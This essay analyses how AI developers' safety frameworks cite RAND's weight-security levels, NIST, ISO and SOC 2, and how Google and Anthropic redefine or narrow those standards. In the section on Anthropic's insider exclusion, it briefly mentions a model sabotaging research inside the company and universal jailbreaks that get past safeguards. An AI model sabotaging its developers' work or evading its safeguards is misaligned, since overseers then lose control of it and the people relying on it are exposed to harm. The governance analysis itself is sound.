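# How AI safety frameworks cite outside standards and change what they mean

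## What it means to cite a standard

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its most capable models. These risks include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and models that speed up AI research. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to write their own, four more joined later, and twelve had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

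In most of these documents, the developer names a level of capability at which a model could do severe harm without extra precautions, says how it will detect that a model has reached that level, and plans what to do then. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists these as the core components of such documents, along with outside involvement "where required or appropriate". One precaution is to guard the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model and can remove its safeguards. METR found measures for weight security in eleven of the twelve frameworks.

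It is hard for a developer to say in public how well it guards its model weights, because a full description would help attackers and a vague one would be useless to readers. The developer can instead cite an outside document and name a level on its scale. The research organisation RAND (2024) had this use in mind when it published five security levels for model weights. It observed that frameworks at the time had no concrete plans for security measures, and offered its levels as a rough blueprint. A shared scale also lets readers compare developers. Citing it gives the developer's document some of the authority of the body that wrote the scale, whether or not the developer adopts all of it.

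"Standard" here means any published specification or guide that one body writes and others can compare their practice with. The definition is broad because developers cite some documents as standards even though their authors deny having written one.

### Goals, requirements, guidance and examples

One standard usually mixes statements of very different force. In a standard on server room security, for example, "Only authorised people reach the servers" is a goal. "The organisation shall log every entry" is a requirement, so an organisation that keeps no log cannot claim to conform. "Managers should review the log monthly" is guidance, and a badge reader on the door is an example measure, one of several ways to meet the goal. A company that adopts only the goal could, in good faith, rely on a receptionist to control access and keep no log.

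The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "may" for a permission, so a reader can tell which of these each sentence states. Many other bodies have no such convention, which leaves readers to work out from context whether a list of measures is binding.

Standards that set goals rather than measures can also be binding. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared seven US security regimes and found that some prescribe measures, some prescribe outcomes, and some scale their demands to the risk. The federal programme for high-risk chemical plants prescribed outcomes through 18 performance standards, administered by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The programme's legal authority lapsed in 2023, and CISA can no longer enforce it. The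 wording of the standards is the same, but a plant that still follows them now decides for itself whether it has met them. Citing a goal without measures can therefore be a meaningful commitment, but that depends largely on whether anyone outside the citing organisation decides when it has reached the goal.

### From "informed by" to "certified to"

Organisations use a few stock phrases to describe their relation to a standard, and some of these phrases commit them to more than others.

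| Wording | What the organisation commits itself to | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| "Informed by" | Having read the document and used something from it | In practice nobody, since almost no conduct would contradict it |
| "Aligned with" | Some likeness in aims, structure or vocabulary, to an extent the organisation chooses | A reader, as far as the organisation says which parts it means |
| "Conforms to" | Meeting every requirement that applies | Anyone with access to the evidence; one unmet requirement refutes the claim |
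| "Certified to" | Having satisfied an independent body, within a stated scope | The certification body; outsiders can look up the certificate and its scope |

"Informed by" and "aligned with" have no agreed definition, but some stronger terms do. ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for checking whether requirements are met, defines a declaration as an organisation's own attestation that it meets the requirements, and certification as attestation by an independent third party. "Compliant with" can mean either, so a reader needs to check which is meant.

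A self-declaration can be credible. Much of the CE marking on goods sold in Europe relies on the maker's own declaration, but the maker must keep a technical file to support it, and the authorities can demand to see that file. A certificate is only as reliable as the check behind it. Mitch and colleagues report that some scanning tools used to verify compliance with the payment card industry's security standard did not consistently detect known vulnerabilities, and that firms with serious unresolved weaknesses sometimes received certificates as a result.

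An organisation cannot conform to a document that contains no requirements, or honestly be certified to it. "Aligned with" is about the strongest true claim it can make about such a document. If a standard has many requirements, however, "aligned with" may mean that the organisation has skipped the hard ones. Readers therefore need to know whether the cited document contains requirements before they can learn much from a hedged phrase like this.

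### The RAND report

RAND's five levels come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) considered attackers first and then defences. They interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and government specialists, and sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, each defined by people, time and money.

| Class | Attackers roughly comparable to | Time | Budget up to | Level meant to thwart them |
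|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals; also insiders, who have fewer resources but real access | Several months | $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, with state resources | A year | $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, with state resources | Years | $1 billion | SL5 |

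The classes also have names, such as "cybercrime syndicates and insider threats" for OC3. These are meant as intuitive illustrations, and the definitions override them.

Next they listed 38 ways of stealing weights and, with the experts, estimated how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed at each. A score of 1 means a chance of at most 20 per cent, and a score of 5 means more than 80 per cent. They initially placed each defence in the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 for the attack it counters. Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so defences against it were first placed at SL3. Armed break-in scores 1 until OC4, where it scores 2. They then adjusted the lists of defences over several rounds of consultation, so the scores alone don't determine the final lists.

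Each security level has two parts, a definition and a benchmark. The definition states a goal, such as that an SL3 system "can likely thwart" OC3 attackers. RAND uses "benchmark" to mean a list of concrete measures, not a test of model ability. It estimates that these measures are the minimum a system needs to meet the level's goal.

Even the goals have more than one wording. The formal definition of an SL5 system is one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The opening of the same chapter is less cautious, describing SL5 as a system protected from such operations, without "plausibly" or "most". Someone who cites only the goal of SL5 still has to choose which wording to use.

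Nevo and colleagues write that their benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", a caveat that Google quotes in its own framework. Security teams should use the lists to inform their decisions, not let the lists overrule them. Developers who rely on the caveat should notice that the report's summary also describes the security levels themselves, which are the goals behind the measures, as "not meant to be used as a standard".

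However, the paper introduced benchmarks because flexible frameworks, which let each organisation set its own security requirements, can leave organisations with "wildly different conceptions" of what it takes to stop the same attacker. It describes this as reasonable for a firm that risks only its own money, but a problem where a break-in would hurt everyone else. It therefore attaches suggested measures to each goal, which puts its levels "closer to the prescriptive approach". According to the paper, benchmarks help distinguish an organisation that consistently falls short of what experts expect from one that reaches the same goal by a slightly different route.

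The two strands are reasonably consistent. RAND expects organisations to depart from single measures, but dropping a whole benchmark is different because it removes the part RAND added to fix a problem it had identified. An organisation that does this breaks none of RAND's rules, but it can hardly claim the precision the benchmark was meant to provide.

RAND SL2 is fairly well defined, but SL4 is much less so, because the experts agreed less about the higher levels. They largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed about fundamentals on SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach for the time being.

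RAND also adopts standards in part. Its SL3 benchmark includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, a US government specification for contractors who hold sensitive but unclassified information. It also anticipates the measures required at the highest level of the Pentagon's certification scheme for the same contractors. That scheme includes a compliance assessment, but RAND says in the entry citing it that it means only the security measures and implies no compliance process. Unlike a developer that keeps a standard's goals and drops its measures, RAND keeps the measures and drops the assessment.

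Two later documents complicate citations of RAND's levels. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's scheme from weights to the techniques and know-how behind them. They kept the attacker classes, renamed the original levels WSL1 to WSL5 (for weights), and added ISL1 to ISL5 (for insights). By their account, a company might reasonably hold its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2, so a citation of "RAND level 4" now needs to specify WSL or ISL. They also repeated the caveat that the benchmarks are not a complete standard. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues took the term SL5 from RAND and began writing such a standard, which RAND had said it was not doing, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Their one-sentence summary of SL5 keeps RAND's "plausibly" but drops "most". The change is small and appears in a summary,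 not a specification, but it shows how easily the meaning of a level can shift as others restate it.

### NIST, ISO and SOC 2

Developers also cite documents about how an organisation runs its affairs, and these are built quite differently from RAND's levels.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework has four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map covers the setting in which a system will operate and the risks that arise there, Measure covers analyzing and tracking those risks, and Manage covers deciding what to do about them. The functions contain 72 subcategories, each phrased as an outcome. The framework is voluntary, as are the suggested actions in its companion playbook, and NIST does not certify anyone. A company can say it has aligned its work with the framework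 whether it has gone through all 72 subcategories or used only the names of the four functions.

ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, on artificial intelligence, are management system standards, which means they concern how an organisation runs a process. To conform, an organisation must define the scope of its system, assess its risks, choose controls to treat them, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. Each standard also has an annex of reference controls, 93 in the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 and 38 in ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. The organisation does not have to apply them all, but it must write a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies any it excludes.

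So ISO allows partial adoption of the standard but requires organisations to record it. Independent certification bodies, not ISO, audit organisations and issue certificates, which some AI developers hold. Outsiders can learn only a limited amount from a certificate, because it covers a stated scope, which may be the whole company or one product line, and the Statement of Applicability often stays private. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 means that an auditor has found that the company manages AI risks in an organised way. It does not establish that any particular model is safe or that its weights would survive an OC3 attack.

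SOC 2 is a type of report that an independent accountant writes under rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company describes its system and its controls, and the accountant gives an opinion on whether those controls meet published criteria. The criteria always cover security, and the company can choose to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over a period of months. Many company websites say "SOC 2 certified", but this is a misnomer because there is no certificate or pass mark, and the accountant can qualify the opinion and list exceptions. Companies normally show the report only to customers and others who agree to keep it confidential, and show everyone else a badge.

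### RAND SL3 with and without its measures

The practical difference between a goal and its measures is easiest to see at SL3. Its goal, in a sentence, is a system that can likely keep the weights from ten experienced professionals with several months and a million dollars, or from an insider such as a senior researcher. The detailed benchmark in RAND's appendix is long. Four of its measures give the flavour:

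- At most 20 people have the ability to make copies of the weights.
- The security team has at least two dozen members or 5 per cent of the organisation's headcount, whichever is larger.
- Staff install critical security updates quickly, for example within two days on personal devices and seven on production systems.
- A well-funded and highly skilled outside team, with employee credentials and access to the code, tries to break in.

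Suppose a developer adopts all of this. An auditor with access can count the people who have copying rights, and 21 is too many. If the company has 2,000 employees, its security team needs 100 members, so 60 is too few. Members of the public can't count these people themselves, but they can at least ask a question whose answer is either true or false, and an employee or regulator who knows the number can contradict a wrong answer.

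If the developer adopts only the goal, its claim is a statement of probability about an attack that may never come. A record with no known thefts does little to support that claim because, as Nevo and colleagues point out, most advanced intrusions persist for years before anyone discovers them. A theft would not quite refute it either, since "likely" allows for some failures. The one fairly direct test is to hire capable attackers and see how far they get, but that test is on the list the developer left out. The company may still run such tests, and may even exceed the benchmark, but an outside reader can't distinguish it from a company that does half of what the benchmark lists.

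The measures give people evidence they can inspect for a claim that would otherwise be a bare assertion, but they are not a substitute for the goal. A company could satisfy every number and still lose its weights through a gap that nobody had listed. Some of RAND's own experts wanted SL3 to be somewhat stricter or laxer. The figures are also RAND's best judgement from 2024, and attackers and tools have changed since then.

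A developer could also replace RAND's measures with its own, using equally specific figures. Readers could then check those figures, compare them with RAND's and dispute the differences. A framework becomes harder to verify when the developer removes RAND's measures without putting anything specific in their place.

### Four questions for any citation

Readers need to know more than a standard's name to judge whether a developer, builder or contractor has cited it fairly. Four questions cover most of what else they need to know.

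1. Which version and which part does the organisation cite? RAND's scheme now has separate levels for weights and for insights, ISO revises its standards, and a goal, a requirement and an example from one document are different things to promise.
2. What does it leave out? The gap may be the measures, the assessment that goes with them, part of the organisation, or a control that the standard itself allows it to exclude.
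3. Where does it state the omission? The statement may stand in the same sentence as the citation, in a footnote, in a separate document, behind a word like "roughly", or nowhere. A redefinition in a plain footnote is not secret, though a reader who sees only the headline claim will miss it.
4. Who checks? It may be an independent auditor, a regulator, a customer with a confidential report in hand, or only the organisation that made the claim.

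## Google's framework: RAND's levels without RAND's measures

Google published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework between May 2024 and April 2026. In the first, it compared its own security levels with RAND's. In the second, it adopted RAND's scale, and ever since it has stated that it is referring to the goals of RAND's levels, not the measures. Google calls its thresholds for dangerous capabilities Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), and it now recommends a security level for the weights of any model that reaches one.

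### Four versions of the wording

In version 1.0, Google listed measures for five levels, numbered 0 to 4. At level 2, it would change its software so that nobody outside the core research team could access the raw weights alone, unless the business needed it. At level 3, developers could open models only on hardened workstations with extra logging. Level 4 required dedicated hardware for the most valuable models, with chips that protect data even while a program is using it. Google roughly matched its levels to RAND's, from "Approximately RAND L3" for level 1 to "Approximately RAND L5" for level 4. It could hardly have been more precise, because RAND had published only an interim paper at that point.

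The accuracy of the comparisons mattered little, because readers could look at Google's own measures instead. Google left a bigger gap by not yet deciding which level a model with, say, dangerous biological knowledge would need.

Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety plans, reviewed this version in *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious* (2024). He was disappointed that the security measures dealt mostly with developers' access to the weights, but he thought it fortunate that Google had matched its levels to RAND's coming report, which he called "much more exhaustive". In May 2024 it was fair for him to give Google some credit for the detail in RAND's report, because Google had not yet excluded any of it.

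Nine months later, in version 2.0, Google dropped its own levels and their measures. In a table, it instead recommended "security controls and detections at a level generally aligned with RAND SL 2" for models that could help with biological or cyber attacks, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. In the text before the table, Google said that by RAND's levels it meant "the security principles in their framework, rather than the benchmarks (i.e. concrete measures)", and it put RAND's caveat about the benchmarks in a footnote.

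The exclusion comes before the table in the section on security, but a reader who went straight to the table might not have guessed it, because "controls and detections" ordinarily means measures. The meaning of "principles" is also a little unclear, because Nevo and colleagues give each level a goal and a benchmark. Google has written "goals/principles" since version 3.0, which mostly clears this up.

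In version 3.0, Google also moved the exclusion to a footnote, where it appears with the words "generally aligned", and shortened the table entries to "Security level 2" and so on. The main text still states that the levels indicate goals or principles in line with RAND's. In version 3.1, Google kept this arrangement and added a glossary, which defines RAND's security levels as indicating "security goals and principles" and omits the benchmarks. The glossary therefore gives an incomplete description of RAND's scale itself, whereas the footnote describes how Google uses it.

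| Version | Security for biological and cyber risk | Where Google excludes RAND's measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Google's own levels 0 to 4, not yet tied to any capability | Nowhere; it lists measures of its own |
| 2.0, February 2025 | "Generally aligned with RAND SL 2" | Main text |
| 3.0, September 2025 | "Security level 2" | Footnote, with "goals/principles" in the main text |
| 3.1, April 2026 | "Security level 2+" | Footnote, with "goals/principles" in the main text |

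Version 3.1 was still the latest on the list that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, kept on its website in July 2026.

Google has stated this redefinition plainly in every version that uses RAND's scale, with a page reference to RAND's report. It has not made much of RAND's name in public either. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the post that announced version 2.0, attributes the new levels only to "wider research". *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) does not mention RAND at all, even in the passage added for version 3.1. A company that wanted to borrow RAND's authority would probably have named RAND in its announcements. Still, the exclusion has become easier to miss over time, and the tables, which people are most likely to quote, now give only a number.

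### Security Level 2+

RAND has no level between SL2 and SL3. Google created one in version 3.1 of its framework, "Security Level 2+", which starts from SL2 and adds measures against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors". Google recommends this level for all three of its misuse CCLs: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, help with cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs. Version 3.0 recommended level 2 for all three.

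Google gives examples of the added measures:

- dedicated teams for insider risk
- background checks and identity verification for staff with sensitive access
- review of training data for signs of tampering
- isolated environments ("sandboxes") for processing untrusted inputs
- test attacks that simulate well-resourced adversaries
- round-the-clock incident response, with staff who actively hunt for intruders

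The attackers Google describes here are close to RAND's OC3, a class whose examples include crime syndicates and insiders and which SL3 should stop. Google promises less protection against them than RAND's SL3 does. RAND says an SL3 system "can likely thwart" OC3 attackers, whereas Google says the measures in 2+ are "designed to address risks from" them. A company could meet Google's description by installing all six measures, even if it still expected a good criminal team to defeat them. Google's examples also have no thresholds. RAND's SL3 benchmark caps the number of people who can copy the weights at 20, but Google gives no number for this at any level.

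The most important difference may be in what Google leaves for the next level, Security Level 3, which "may include" further measures to prevent unilateral access (access by one person acting alone). If those measures belong to level 3, a developer at 2+ can presumably still have employees who can reach the weights without a second person's approval. Background checks and insider-risk teams make it less likely that such an employee steals the weights and more likely that someone notices, but they don't stop the employee from copying them. In version 1.0, Google treated restrictions on unilateral access as a separate level and compared them with RAND's levels 3 to 4, so it has been fairly consistent about where they belong.

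There is some reason to doubt that security at Google improved much in April 2026, when the recommendation rose from 2 to 2+. When Stein-Perlman criticised the thin list of measures in version 1.0, a member of DeepMind's staff commented that the list left out many of RAND's measures because Google already had them. The commenter gave two examples from RAND's level 3, an insider threat programme and advanced red-teaming (test attacks by skilled teams). Google now lists both as additions that distinguish 2+ from SL2. The commenter admitted not knowing the details personally, so this isn't strong evidence. But version 3.1's passage on employees misusing models describes background checks as one of Google's existing "baseline controls", and background checks are also on the 2+ list.

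Google can reasonably recommend measures it already takes, because it presents its levels as the minimum that any developer of such models should apply, and other developers may have no insider-risk team. But because Google already takes these measures, the step from 2 to 2+ does not measure how much harder its weights are to steal.

Readers have mostly taken the new grade at face value. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a team member at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, welcomes a "heightened Security Level 2+ standard" that builds on RAND's SL2, and says that earlier versions recommended "RAND Security Level 2". The review is careful and criticises other points, such as the thin section on governance, but it does not mention that Google excludes RAND's measures, perhaps because the reviewer thought this too minor to include. People who rely on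 the review will think that the baseline is RAND's SL2 in full. By September 2026 the grade had reached the advertising trade press, where Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, used it in the headline as though it were a level on an established scale.

Google explains in a footnote that "security level N" corresponds to RAND SL N, but this rule cannot work for level 2+, because RAND doesn't define an SL 2+. Google adds to the confusion by using RAND's abbreviation for this level anyway, writing "SL 2+" in its notes on levels 3 and 4.

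### Google's case against SL3 for biological and chemical weapons

The new grade is aimed at roughly the attackers that SL3 covers, but Google recommends it instead of SL3. In its reasoning on CBRN weapons, Google concedes that defences against some of these threats are hard to build, so a theft or leak of the weights "could be highly damaging". But it argues that the people who would gain most from the model's help have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be able to steal the weights at the level of RAND's OC3. Protection against OC3 would therefore guard against thieves who have less use for the model.

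Here Google relies on one of the concrete parts of RAND's scheme, the attacker classes. RAND defines OC3 by people, time and money, so a reader can picture the group that Google considers out of reach for a would-be poisoner and dispute the claim. The attacker classes are more informative in this passage than the security levels are anywhere in the document.

A weak step in the argument is its assumption that the thief and the user are the same person. A criminal group with no interest in biology could steal the weights to sell them or to extort money from Google, and a disgruntled employee could post them online. People with few resources would then have them too. Google mentions leaks as a danger in the first half of its rationale but considers only theft by the end user in the second.

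The measures in 2+ partly address this objection, because they target insiders and well-funded criminals. But Google did not revise its reasoning to match. The rationale in version 3.1 is almost word for word the one that Google gave in version 3.0 for plain level 2. It implies that protection against OC3-like attackers is unnecessary, yet version 3.1 recommends adding some. Google changed its mind about the threat, or at least about how much to say about it, but does not explain why it stopped at 2+.

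Google hardly considers the attacker's strength when it chooses a level for the other two misuse CCLs. It accepts that states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, and states are far more capable than the attackers 2+ is meant to stop. But it argues that better automated defence would limit the harm after a theft, and that higher security would hold back innovation too much. For manipulation, it argues that harm would come slowly and that society could defend itself. A company is entitled to make cost-benefit arguments like these, but they have little to do with which attackers will come, and readers will take the level's name to mean that it should stop particular attackers.

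### The "otherwise adequate" route

Google's framework does not require a model that reaches a CCL to be secured at the recommended level. Under version 3.1, Google will accept the model's security if the measures reach that level, or if "we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". Google's examples of grounds for that assessment are measures already in place, and security that matches or exceeds that of other models with similar capabilities or risks. It will also accept lower security if it judges that releasing the weights openly would do more good than harm. The alternative to meeting the recommended level also applies to the CCLs on AI research, including the one with a recommended level of 4.

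Google added this route in version 3.0. In version 1.0, Google said that if a model neared a dangerous capability before the right protections were ready, it would put development or deployment on hold, or take other steps to keep the model from reaching that capability unprotected. In version 2.0, Google said only that its response "may involve" such a hold. It also warned that its adoption of the whole framework might depend on what other companies did. Google has since removed that warning, which makes the later versions firmer in one respect, but the comparison with other companies is now part of the test for each model.

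A new Google model might reach the CBRN threshold, for which the recommended security level is 2+, while Google's security falls short of that level. If a competitor protects a similarly capable model at level 2, and Google's security is at least as good, Google may judge its own security adequate under the test and continue. If the competitor has a similar clause, it can cite Google's security in turn, and neither company has to reach the level that Google calls the minimum for the field.

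Google argues that extra security achieves little when a thief can get an equivalent model elsewhere. This is right if the equivalent model is free to download, but much less convincing if it would also have to be stolen, because a company that matches a competitor's weak security gives thieves a second target. If thieves have a 10 per cent chance of stealing each of two similar models, and the two attempts are independent, the chance that they steal at least one is 19 per cent, almost double the chance with a single model.

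Google has loosened this comparison. In version 2.0, it wrote that it might lower a recommended level if a model was no more capable than widely available ones that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Since version 3.0, it has dropped the condition about severe risks and required only that the other models be publicly available and have weaker security.

In practice, Google can tell whether it matches a competitor only if it knows how well the competitor guards its weights, and developers mostly publish just the name of a level. If they follow Google in detaching those names from any measures, two companies that both announce "level 2" could have very different defences. In its post on version 2.0, Google DeepMind stresses that security is a collective-action problem and that developers should work towards "common industry standards". This is a good argument, and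 it calls for a level that outsiders can verify, because a company that fears being undercut needs to be able to tell whether others are keeping up.

In version 3.1, Google introduced lower thresholds called Tracked Capability Levels, which mark significant but not severe risk. Google recommends no security level for them. For a model at the tracked level for CBRN weapons, Google relies only on its own judgement that the model's security is adequate or that open release is worth the risk.

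### What RAND's caveat permits

Google defends excluding RAND's benchmarks by accurately quoting RAND's caveat, which includes advice to let the benchmarks inform decisions. A security team following that advice would go through the list, adopt what made sense and have reasons for departing from the rest. Google's staff may well do this, but Google doesn't say so in the framework, and the public meaning it gives to "level 2" doesn't depend on whether anyone there consulted RAND's appendix.

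Some of RAND's measures would not suit Google. The SL3 benchmark asks for a security team of at least 5 per cent of the organisation's headcount. Google's parent company, Alphabet, employs more than 150,000 people, so a literal reading would require over 7,500 security staff, most of whom would have nothing to do with model weights. Google could explain this departure in a sentence, and few people would object. The caveat is meant for cases like this. Setting aside every measure at every level without discussing any of them is a much bigger departure.

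The caveat is a better defence at some levels than at others. RAND's experts disagreed about fundamentals at SL4, the level for models that could automate AI research, so a goal may be all that anyone can responsibly cite there. Google acknowledges that RAND did not design its scale for that risk and calls it only "the most useful reference in this area". But Google also builds on SL2 for three of its five CCLs, and there it leaves out RAND's list of measures, which most of those experts would have accepted.

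Google's other reason is that it expects concrete measures "to evolve substantially" as research on AI security advances. They will, but Google could publish a dated list and revise it, as it has revised the whole framework three times in two years. Version 3.0 did include a short list for level 2, with items such as physical security, secure storage of models and detection of suspicious activity. The categories were too broad to audit, but they gave some indication of what the level required. Version 3.1 drops the list and gives examples only of what the plus adds to SL2, not of what SL2 itself contains.

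Secrecy would be a stronger reason, though Google does not offer it in this passage. But RAND's list is already public. Google could state that it meets the SL2 benchmark except for certain items it has replaced, then show the replacements to an auditor in private. Version 1.0 mentions hardened workstations and special chips, which suggests that Google can describe some of its defences without much fear of helping thieves.

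### Testing the goal from outside

If Google means its levels as goals, it could show that it meets them. RAND's goals are unusually well suited to testing, because an outside firm can hire people who match an attacker class. For SL2, that means one capable person with several weeks and up to $10,000.

If "likely thwart" means that an attack has at most a 20 per cent chance of success, the cut-off for RAND's lowest score, then by a rough calculation 14 failed attempts on the weights, each by a different independent tester, would be fairly good evidence that the system meets the goal. If the true chance of success were above 20 per cent, all 14 attempts would fail less than 5 per cent of the time (0.8^14 is about 0.044). The combined budget for these attempts would be $140,000. For OC3 attackers, the same exercise would cost up to $14 million and take far longer. Google could afford that,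 though probably not for every model.

Such tests have limits. Hired testers are not allowed to bribe or threaten employees, but real thieves might. Attempts by people with similar training are not fully independent. A system that passes in March can be vulnerable to a new technique in June. The public would still learn more from the result than from a level with no measures attached.

Google already does some testing. It writes in version 3.1 that its security infrastructure "is subject to penetration testing and other kinds of assessments", and that it uses the results to make improvements. The framework does not include those results, the testers' budget, or whether the testers work for Google. Google is more open about its models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on independent external testing for CBRN, cyber and manipulation risks.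 A similar short statement about the weights, with the attackers' resources and how far they got, would reveal little that a thief could use. It would also let Google keep its objection to fixed lists of measures, because the evidence would bear directly on whether Google meets the goal.

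## Anthropic's policy: its own safety levels and "roughly in line with RAND SL4"

Google applies RAND's security levels to itself, but Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses its own AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In its 2025 and 2026 policies, Anthropic does not promise to meet any RAND level. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, still uses outside standards, first as a model for the ASLs and later as guidance to follow "where appropriate". Since February 2026, Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry have also included a RAND level.

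### What the levels took from biosafety

In version 1.0 of its policy (September 2023), Anthropic modelled its safety levels loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous microbes. A joint manual from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health describes the laboratory practices, safety equipment and building design for each of the four biosafety levels. At level 3, for example, people enter through two self-closing doors, and air flows from clean areas towards contaminated ones. At level 4, staff use sealed cabinets or wear full-body suits with their own air supply. An inspector can check for physical features such as the doors. The manual is formally advisory, but funding conditions and the rules on the most dangerous pathogens give it considerable force.

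Anthropic borrowed biosafety's numbered levels and the principle that more dangerous material needs stricter containment. It had to define the levels itself, because physical controls such as airflow don't protect computer files. The biosafety manual describes its top level as fully as the others, but Anthropic (2026) explained in a post on version 3.0 that it had deliberately left ASL-4 and beyond largely undefined, hoping to fill them in as it learned more. Anthropic also both writes the ASLs and applies them, while a university laboratory can't decide for itself what biosafety level 3 means.

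The analogy with biosafety levels became a little closer in version 2.0 (October 2024). Biologists use separate scales for microbes (risk groups) and laboratories (biosafety levels). Anthropic had used "ASL" for both models and safeguards, but from version 2.0 it used the term only for safeguards. Readers are unlikely to take ASL-3 as a claim to meet biosafety level 3, but the borrowed name gave them nothing to check.

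### The promised list of measures

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic promised a fuller list of its ASL-3 security measures once RAND published its report on model weights. RAND published it in May 2024, and Stein-Perlman noted that year that no list had followed.

Anthropic has since published two documents that partly provide one. The first appeared alongside version 2.0. Anthropic (2026) described 17 kinds of planned security control on its page of policy updates, such as fake model weights to lure intruders and sweeps of its offices for listening devices. It called the descriptions "non-binding" and did not mention RAND. Anthropic was moving away from lists in the policy itself at the time, and the changelog describes the new ASL-3 requirements as "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused".

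The second document is Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which it released in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. This describes measures already in place:

- Limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights are so large that a slow connection gives the security team time to notice a theft. At one megabyte per second, for example, two terabytes would take 23 days to copy. Anthropic gives no figure for its own limit and calls the control preliminary.
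- Two-party control. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically.
- Software allowlisting, which stops unapproved programs from running on staff devices.
- Extra review of changes to sensitive code.

These are a selection from "more than 100 new controls", so the May 2025 document is fuller than anything before it but not complete. It came out a year after RAND's report, and by then Anthropic had replaced the version of its policy that contained the promise. I would count the promise as partly kept, except that the original connection with RAND is gone. Under the policy then in force, Anthropic was to align "where appropriate" with existing guidance, such as RAND's report. In the part of the document that addresses this point, Anthropic lists its certificates and some US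 government guidance, but not RAND's report.

The document gives only one number that can be compared with RAND's benchmark for SL3. Anthropic reports that 5.2 per cent of its employees work in "security and security-adjacent roles", against RAND's minimum of 5 per cent. This appears to meet the minimum, although "security-adjacent" could cover people whom RAND would not count. Anthropic does not give the number of employees who can copy the weights, which RAND caps at 20, or its deadlines for installing critical updates. It hires outside experts to attack its systems but does not say whether they start with an employee's credentials, as RAND recommends.

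### The insider exclusion

Version 2.2 of the policy took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4. The only substantive change from Version 2.1 was to a footnote on insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promises controls against "basic insider risk" and excludes "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders".

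Anthropic defines a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill. The term covers anyone who has persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. A skilled hacker in the accounts department who has no such access is therefore a "basic" insider. The exclusion of sophisticated insiders covers the employees best placed to steal the weights.

In the changelog, Anthropic gives different reasons for different types of risk. For weapons, it worries about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It considers this less likely to result from theft than from a universal jailbreak, a prompting technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, and it argues that the few employees capable of theft don't change the risk much. For models that could automate AI research, it worries mainly that a model will sabotage work inside the company,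 which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

The argument about sabotage is reasonable. The argument about weapons is weaker, because a single employee who posts the weights online gives everyone a model without safeguards. Anthropic aims to patch a jailbreak within days or weeks, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. The number of employees able to leak the weights therefore matters less than the chance of a leak.

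Anthropic addressed this possibility nine months later in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, which considers a thief who makes a stolen model widely available. Anthropic judges this unlikely, partly because the weights are hard to steal and partly because it might notice the copies and shut them down. The first reason gives little reassurance about people who already have access.

The same report explains the exclusion differently. Anthropic writes that sophisticated insiders and capable state attackers remain out of scope because defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". In 2025 it had argued that the protection was unnecessary. Both explanations could be true. A security level can exclude attackers who add little risk and still be based on the threat, but if it excludes attackers because the company cannot yet stop them, it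 is based on the company's current defenses.

Anthropic also faced consequences if it failed to meet the old definition. Under version 2.2, if a model required ASL-3 security and the company could not provide it, the company would need equally strong interim measures and would pause training of comparable or more capable models. As a last resort, it would delete the weights. The timing makes it fair to suspect that Anthropic narrowed the standard in order to pass, though none of this proves it.

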